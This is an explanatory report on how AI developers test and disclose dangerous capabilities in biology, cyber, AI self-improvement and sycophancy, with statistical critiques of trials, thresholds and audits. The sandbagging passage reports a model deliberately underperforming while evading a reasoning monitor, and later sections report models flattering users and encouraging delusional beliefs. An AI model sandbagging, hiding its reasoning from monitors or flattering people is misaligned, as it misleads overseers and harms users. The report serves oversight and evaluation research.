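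For groups this small, a 95% range extends 2.12 standard errors in each direction. The observed difference was 38 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 25 to 51. The table also covers two other possible meanings of "plus or minus 13", with approximate ranges for the uplift ratio.

| Meaning of "± 13" | 95% range for the difference | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 25 to 51 points | 1.7 to 3.7 |
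| 95% confidence interval for each average | 21 to 55 points | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Standard error of each average | −1 to 77 points | 0.8 to 8.3 |

All three ranges for the ratio include Anthropic's limit of 2.8, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below it. If 13 points is the standard error, the trial could not even show that Claude helped. If it is the standard deviation, Anthropic would still have needed more than 100 people in each group to put the whole range below 2.8.

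Anthropic has continued to run trials of this kind. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the company's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports average scores ranging from 27% in the control group to 68% with Mythos Preview. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6.

### A trial in a laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's tests of planning as imperfect substitutes for real situations, in which people also need materials, persistence and practical skill. In 2024, the company ran a laboratory experiment with eight people. It saw no benefit from Claude, but the tasks were basic and the people without Claude did surprisingly well.

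*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger experiment. The researchers randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions for the tasks, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

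The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results do not show a benefit, but they are only weak evidence against one, because the 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

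The range is wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The researchers also combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

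Opus 4 was among the models available in both trials, so the models alone don't explain the different results. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit for a document, which language models are good at writing, while Hong and colleagues required a physical product that passed a test. Hong's control group also had eight weeks to learn from the internet, compared with two days at most in Anthropic's trial. People in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

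The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, which a beginner might not notice. However, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

The two results are easy to reconcile if AI in 2025 helped people plan much more than it helped them do the work. Anthropic's planning trial probably overstates how much an attacker would gain. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, since models and users are improving.

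The laboratory trial received some of its funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members build some of the models in the trial, though the researchers state that funders had no authority over the design.

### Cyber tests

Capture-the-flag exercises come from hacking contests. The model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a secret piece of text, the flag. The tests are cheap to run, and they are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own set of exercises because models were scoring near the maximum. A high score doesn't prove that a model can attack software that professionals have worked hard to protect.

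Tests of exploit writing use flaws from real software. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks that OpenAI used for Astra, has 869 such flaws. The model gets credit only if it runs its own code on the target and a second AI system confirms that it used the intended flaw. ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%, gives partial credit for intermediate steps and doesn't require the intended flaw. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. The attack depended on Astra's memory of old flaws, which would help less against software with no known flaws.

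Vulnerability discovery is harder, because the model must first find a flaw that nobody has reported. OpenAI's main evidence for Astra's Critical rating came from tests of this kind on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts were allowed to supervise the model and check its results, but not to give it ideas. Up to 64 subagents, or helper copies of the model, could work on each target.

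Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the public version. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. These results are hard to dismiss, because Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody knew about.

Other tests use simulated networks, often called cyber ranges, in which the model must get into one machine and then move on to others. They show whether it can keep to a plan through a long attack. If nobody is watching the simulated network for intruders, the results are a weaker guide to how the model would do against a well-run organisation. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also ran shorter exercises on separate skills. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, but only 52%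 of the time at evasion.

### How the number of attempts changes a score

Many developers let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts therefore has a 41% chance of solving the task within five attempts, 72% within twelve and 99% within fifty.

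In a comparison of 2025 models, the Future of Life Institute found that companies differed in how many attempts they gave a model at a test. Anthropic reported some biology results from five attempts, OpenAI reported capture-the-flag results from 12, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 in cyber tests. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not mention their elicitation methods.

The formula is only a rough guide, because some tasks are harder than others. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest will score 10% however many times it tries. Readers therefore need both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once.

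On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, the size of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how success is measured. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, 50% more than Sol's six. But Astra's average success rate was 59%, more than twice Sol's 27%. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came from five attempts at each flaw, so it succeeded at least once with every flaw but may have failed on some attempts.

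The number of attempts a test should allow depends on whether an attacker can recognise a success. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, so they can run a model many times and keep the one result that does. On a set of biology questions that tested creativity, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when graders took its best answer out of 30. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because a beginner in biology usually can't tell which of several answers is correct. It still used the best of five attempts in one of its long virology tasks, where the same argument seems to apply, though this was at least cautious because it made the model look more dangerous.

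### From scores to a published level

Companies sometimes assign a capability level before their test results are clear. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though every new model could be rated High in cybersecurity. It had issued a similar warning about biology a month before it released ChatGPT agent, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

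A High rating soon stopped distinguishing between OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in both areas, including Luna, the cheapest. Customers can still infer from the rating which safeguards to expect, but not which of the three models is most dangerous.

Whether a model is rated High or Critical depends partly on how much human help it gets. OpenAI placed Sol below Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Yet OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a related model for security work, to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's protections. Astra's browser and operating system attacks were different because the model worked without hints.

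The outside evidence on Astra was less clear than OpenAI's own. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on its own staff's tests when it decided to call Astra Critical.

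Anthropic's levels are narrower, and in September 2026 the company placed Claude Opus 5.5 in CB-1 (known weapons) but not CB-2 (new weapons). In June, it had decided that Mythos 5, a stronger model, had not reached CB-2 either, but it was less sure, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

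Anthropic then changed the definition. Its threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. By its August 2026 risk report, the threshold covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its models might give attackers significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been hard to defend under the old wording. There may be a good case for the new definition, since "significantly help" is vague, but a finding of "not CB-2" in September 2026 gives less assurance than it would have a year earlier.

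The decision also relies on evidence that outsiders can't easily reproduce. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which independently assessed Anthropic's conclusion on Mythos 5.1, notes that the company depends on tests that need a lot of human work. It found that Anthropic had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May 2026, about three months before releasing Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's November card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 again put the models below CB-2.

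In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest released models for cyber work and compared them with earlier ones on named benchmarks, but its summary didn't assign them a level like OpenAI's Critical. Anthropic's August risk report also left cyber out of its core threat models, an omission thezvi called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Customers who want to know whether Mythos 5.1 is as dangerous as Astra would have to compare individual benchmarks, which the two companies may run differently.

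### When a developer cannot rule it out

The language of these reports has changed since 2023, when OpenAI listed weapons tasks that GPT-4 had failed. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had the abilities in its ASL-3 level, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It was confident that the model lacked the abilities in ASL-4, which include significant help to state weapons programmes.

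A developer may be unable to rule out a danger because the model is close to dangerous, or because the tests are too easy or too small to tell. Both were probably true of Opus 4. It did much better than earlier models on several tests, though experts still found serious errors in its answers. The virology questions had become too easy to measure further improvement, and the uplift trial was too small to show whether the model was over the limit.

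A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitoring system that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same system caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret. The test doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to, but the result makes low scores less reassuring.

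A developer that gives a model a precautionary classification has applied certain safeguards and no longer trusts its tests to rule out the need for them. It has not necessarily seen the model help a novice make a weapon. These classifications are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company with weak tests may never find a reason for concern.

A precautionary classification can be temporary, as it was for Astra's cyber skills. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level. In the system card of 3 September, it called the model Critical outright. In biology, OpenAI was still treating its newest model as High on a precautionary basis nearly 14 months after ChatGPT agent, and said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

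## Developers' own tests for AI self-improvement and sycophancy

Developers can't test AI self-improvement as directly as they can test cyber skill, because they want to know how fast a whole company's research is moving and how much of that speed comes from AI. So they combine tests on small tasks with records of how their own staff use models. For sycophancy, they have plenty of conversations to study but need a way to tell flattery from politeness or honest agreement.

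### Research tasks with a score

The simplest tests give a model an engineering task. SWE-Bench Pro contains problems from real software projects, and METR's RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a training program run faster. In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench. The best agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours. Success at short tasks was therefore a poor predictor of success at long projects. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that both benchmarks may be getting too easy for the strongest models.

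Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up working code. Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up, compared with fourfold for skilled humans, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. This 13-fold difference doesn't measure overall research ability, because a model can time its code after every change and keep the fastest version, but has no similar way to find out which experiment is worth running.

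In CoBench, another Anthropic test, the model must find the root causes of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems Claude Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. In his commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, thezvi gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

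Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on CoBench, even though the selection of problems put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. Either Mythos 5 is no better at this kind of diagnosis, or the test can't distinguish between models whose scores are a few points apart. CoBench also leaves out much of a researcher's job, since someone had already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving.

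### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates Claude's part in the company's AI research on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of that work but had not reached AL5 in any area.

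The 26% figure depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and how much weight it gives each one. A company that counted many small coding jobs separately would get a higher figure than one that gave more weight to planning. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise since February is probably more informative than the level, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

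That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge the results, and decide whether to scale or stop a system.

OpenAI supported the claim with data on how its researchers used coding agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours per person per day. Before June, total agent time had been less than human time. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

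These figures measure how much the agents run. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, 3.1 agent-workdays is the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Six hours spent on a wrong approach add as much to the total as six hours spent on a right one.

OpenAI's data on success are closer to what an outsider needs. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the definition of the intern includes tasks that take several days. OpenAI also excluded sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, this would make the agents look more reliable than they are.

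OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. Work in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. Some of the most convincing evidence was informal. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

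### Why coding can speed up more than research

By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and BeInCrypto reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not think the research was twice as fast. These claims are compatible because writing code is only part of research.

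Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent writing code. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 50/8 + 50, or about 56 days, so it is 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days. Under Amdahl's law, when a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Anthropic has described the same effect in its own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code.

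By the same formula, if the 26% of the work that Claude leads needed no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people still have to check its work.

Charnock and colleagues cite a much higher estimate from Anthropic's staff, who reported that Mythos Preview had raised their own productivity fourfold on average. Even if the staff are right, they still need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that writes code faster doesn't supply more chips. Quadrupling research labour would double the speed of progress if progress rose with the square root of labour, and make it about 1.6 times as fast if it rose with the cube root.

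The staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to prefer measurements to surveys.

One of OpenAI's measures, the number of experiments per active experimenter, reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI agents.

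### Anthropic's threshold and how it changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways for a model to cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

The second test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. That rate must be double both the rate the company would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

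Doubling the rate of progress would square a year's gains. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together have the same effect as a ninefold scale-up. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9).

The company treats the threshold as an early warning because its main fear is much more extreme. According to thezvi, the company's August report describes a scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. At the baseline in Anthropic's example, this would fit between 3 and 10.5 years of progress into one.

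Anthropic has struggled to define this danger. In October 2024, it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating AI development. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July.

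The July revision settled how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose easy improvements run out and progress would fall to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools bring it back to that rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been otherwise, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out and there would be no runaway acceleration.

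This is a reasonable rule for detecting a runaway, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its progress without crossing the second part of the threshold. If the forces slowing progress then weakened, progress could soon accelerate. The rule also leaves Anthropic to decide what caused a change in pace. On the company's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Mythos was several months ahead of the trend. Anthropic believes AI assistance did not cause the jump, so the jump did not count towards the threshold.

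The revised rule took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August report. thezvi found the new wording acceptable but harder to parse. His broader objection is that companies should honour a threshold even when they come to think a particular case shouldn't count, because otherwise they will find reasons to change the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient. That seems right, but so does Anthropic's defence that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of rapid self-improvement and has been hard to put into practice.

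### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Unlike system cards, which come out with each new model, Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months and cover all of its released models and some that it uses only internally. The company must explain how dangerous it thinks the models are with safeguards in place, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

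The August report covers the company's models and activities as of 15 July. The July revision allows this coverage date to be up to 30 days before publication, which gives staff time to check their work but can mean the report misses important news. Opus 5, for example, came out later in July, so the report did not have to cover it.

Anthropic's reports must cover an internal model if the company decides that the model could pose much greater risks of automated research or serious misbehaviour than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this applies to any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic makes both decisions itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it has missed or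 excluded a model.

The August report describes two unreleased models. Model 1 is similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capabilities index, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. Its lead on CoBench was larger. Without the report, the public might never have learned that either model existed.

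Anthropic may redact material to obey the law, protect intellectual property, prevent harm or protect people's privacy. Since a revision in July, it has had to disclose each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. The revision also requires Anthropic to share the complete text with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. A smaller group makes leaks less likely, but fewer people could notice if the public version were misleading.

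Anthropic must obtain outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and contains redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether these conditions apply, so if they conclude that its models are below the threshold, no outside review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can still request a review at any time.

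Anthropic has allowed reviews that its rules did not require. METR (2026) examined the automated-research section of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. Claude's abilities had exceeded what the autonomy tests could measure, so the argument relied heavily on a staff survey, which also had problems. For this review, METR saw five passages omitted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

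METR reached a more favourable but still mixed conclusion about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, so readers of the public version can't fully check either view. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

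### What happens before release

A system card published at release may come too late for a model that speeds up AI research, because such a model can have its main effect inside the company, months before a customer sees it. It can help build a stronger successor, and if it is faulty or someone has tampered with it, it can damage the successor's training data or distort the research meant to keep the successor safe. By contrast, a model that could help someone make a weapon does most of its harm once outsiders can use or steal it.

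Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on the models they use for privileged internal tasks, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can also use them. Developers would state how each model relates to the public ones, how it scores on a few public benchmarks, how long it typically works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The reports would also cover safeguards, forbidden uses and the number of staff with access. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

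There are serious objections to such disclosure. News that a company is moving computing power towards internal research could encourage its rivals to do the same, and details of how it uses a model could reveal valuable methods. Charnock and colleagues would limit public reports to summaries, delay some details, and give sensitive figures to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. They concede that summaries can't remove one disincentive to disclose, the risk that a regulator may dislike what it learns.

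California and the European Union already require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies exactly what developers should disclose. Companies have published some figures of their own. In September, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work during one week in July, which it called a conservative estimate. OpenAI reported that in the week after it tightened restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Limiting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

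Anthropic has encouraged other developers to release comparable measurements regularly, and OpenAI has said that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. For now, the two companies' figures are hard to compare because there is no way to convert Anthropic's 26% into OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays.

### How developers score sycophancy

The simplest sycophancy test uses paired prompts. A tester shows the model the same poem twice, once saying they wrote it and once saying they found it. If the model praises the poem more when the tester claims to have written it, the difference is a measure of flattery. In other tests, the tester asks a factual question and replies to a correct answer with "Are you sure?" to see how often the model backs down. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) used both kinds of test. It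 also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so training a model to please people can teach it to flatter them.

Paired prompts take few resources to run and give precise results, but they miss problems that develop slowly. A model might correct a false belief at first but start to endorse it after the user has repeated it ten times. Developers therefore have another model simulate the user in a long conversation. The results depend on how realistic the simulated user is, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

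Long conversations can't be scored against an answer key, so a third model, called the judge, usually scores them. A judge can misclassify warmth as flattery, or miss flattery in a reply that sounds critical but concedes the main point. It may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. In some cases it lacks the information to determine whether the user is right, and therefore whether the model should have agreed.

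Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results when sycophancy is rare. Suppose 5% of replies are sycophantic, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then flags 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25% of all replies, and more than half of those are false alarms. If a new model halves the true rate to 2.5%, the flagged rate falls only to about 7.1%, a drop of 23% rather than 50%.

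A developer can correct for this by having people label a sample of replies to estimate the judge's error rates. If the judge flags a share m of all replies, including a share t of the sycophantic ones and a share f of the rest, the true rate is (m − f)/(t − f). In the example, this gives (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 5%. The correction works only if people agree on what counts as sycophancy and the judge makes errors at similar rates for both models. A score published without the judge's error rates is hard to interpret.

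### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

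OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's replies and trains it to produce more replies like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It concluded that its changes had together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the problem worse in some cases.

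Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small number of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive data, and later called this the wrong decision.

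The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured whether people liked the model's replies, which was much the same thing the update had trained the model on. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in such a trial because of its flattery. The testers' unease was better evidence, but it was vague and unquantified, so it was easy to overrule.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including those involving deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to let some users test updates early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It had not announced the April update in advance because it considered the change subtle, and it promised to explain such updates better.

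### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings in August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to allow the tests. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, while OpenAI's concentrated on jailbreaks, false statements, scheming, and whether Claude followed the right instructions when several conflicted.

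Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the testing relied on an automated auditor based on Claude, which invented situations and played the user over many turns. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to have delusional beliefs. This was especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, the more capable general-purpose models from each company. They usually pushed back at first and suggested that the user seek help, but became more supportive after a few turns, a change that a single-question test would have missed.

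Anthropic published an unflattering result about its own flagship, which makes the findings more believable. But the comparison was not fair, because Anthropic knew how to work with Claude much better than with OpenAI's models and had designed its tests while developing Claude. It also tested OpenAI's models through the API, so the results may not match what people saw in ChatGPT. By the time the companies published, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic Opus 4.1, so the findings did not cover their newest models.

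### Sycophancy scores in later disclosures

OpenAI included sycophancy results in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. On a test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, a reduction of 64%. In OpenAI's preliminary measurement of real conversations, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, because a company can train a model to do well on a fixed set of questions more easily than it can change millions of real conversations.

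In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest models, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations. But it also gave them real conversations in which an older Claude had already been sycophantic, and asked them to continue. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of these, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

The second test is harder because the model must contradict what it appears to have said earlier. The two results suggest that the models had become much less likely to start flattering someone but were still bad at stopping once they had started. Someone who saw only the first result would think the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic also reported that it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and that users could find this excessive.

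### Whether sycophancy should have a threshold

The GPT-4o case is the best argument for a threshold. OpenAI had favourable user data and a vague warning from its testers, and it followed the data. If it had set a maximum sycophancy score beforehand, it would have had to measure sycophancy, and a bad result would have been much harder to dismiss. A company that relies on customer satisfaction will also tend to allow too much flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more.

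The main argument against a limit on sycophancy is that any number would be arbitrary. Even a low rate would affect many conversations, since 0.1% of 100 million a day is 100,000. A company could also pass by choosing easier prompts or a more lenient judge, or by training its model to disagree with people who are right. Haiku 4.5's excessive pushback suggests this last risk is real.

A relative limit would avoid some of these problems. A developer could promise not to release an update that does significantly worse than the current model on the same prompts with the same judge. This would probably have stopped the April 2025 update, and it requires no agreement on how much flattery is acceptable. But it would need new prompts frequently, and it would not fix a current model that is already too sycophantic.

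The case for an absolute limit is stronger for the most serious failures, such as encouraging a person in a mental health crisis to act on a delusion or stop taking medicine. People broadly agree that a model should never do this, and experts can write realistic test conversations. But it is hard to show that such failures are rare enough. A model that passes all of 3,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

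## What audits of published reports find

Developers write their own safety reports, so several groups of researchers have compared the reports to find what is missing. Some audits check whether a report describes its tests well enough for outsiders to judge them. Others count how many models have any published results. The most detailed reports come from a few American-owned companies, and even those have left out basic facts about the tests.

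### A checklist for test reports

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of what a developer should publish about a test. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in 2025 after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out uplift trials and expert red-teaming.

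The checklist has 28 items in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test is meant to detect, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to bring out the model's ability |
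| Model's performance | Average or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did on the same test, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, forecasts, the time allowed for review before release, and any disagreements |

Without details such as the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards, readers can't compare one developer's scores with another's.

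A developer can withhold sensitive details and still get credit for an item if it says it withheld them because they are sensitive and a third party vouches for what it withheld. This is a sensible way to handle information hazards, because without the third party, companies could cite security for any omission.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered these three because they were among the most detailed available, so its findings describe the best practice of the time. All three came out before STREAM existed, so a low score doesn't mean that a company ignored the standard.

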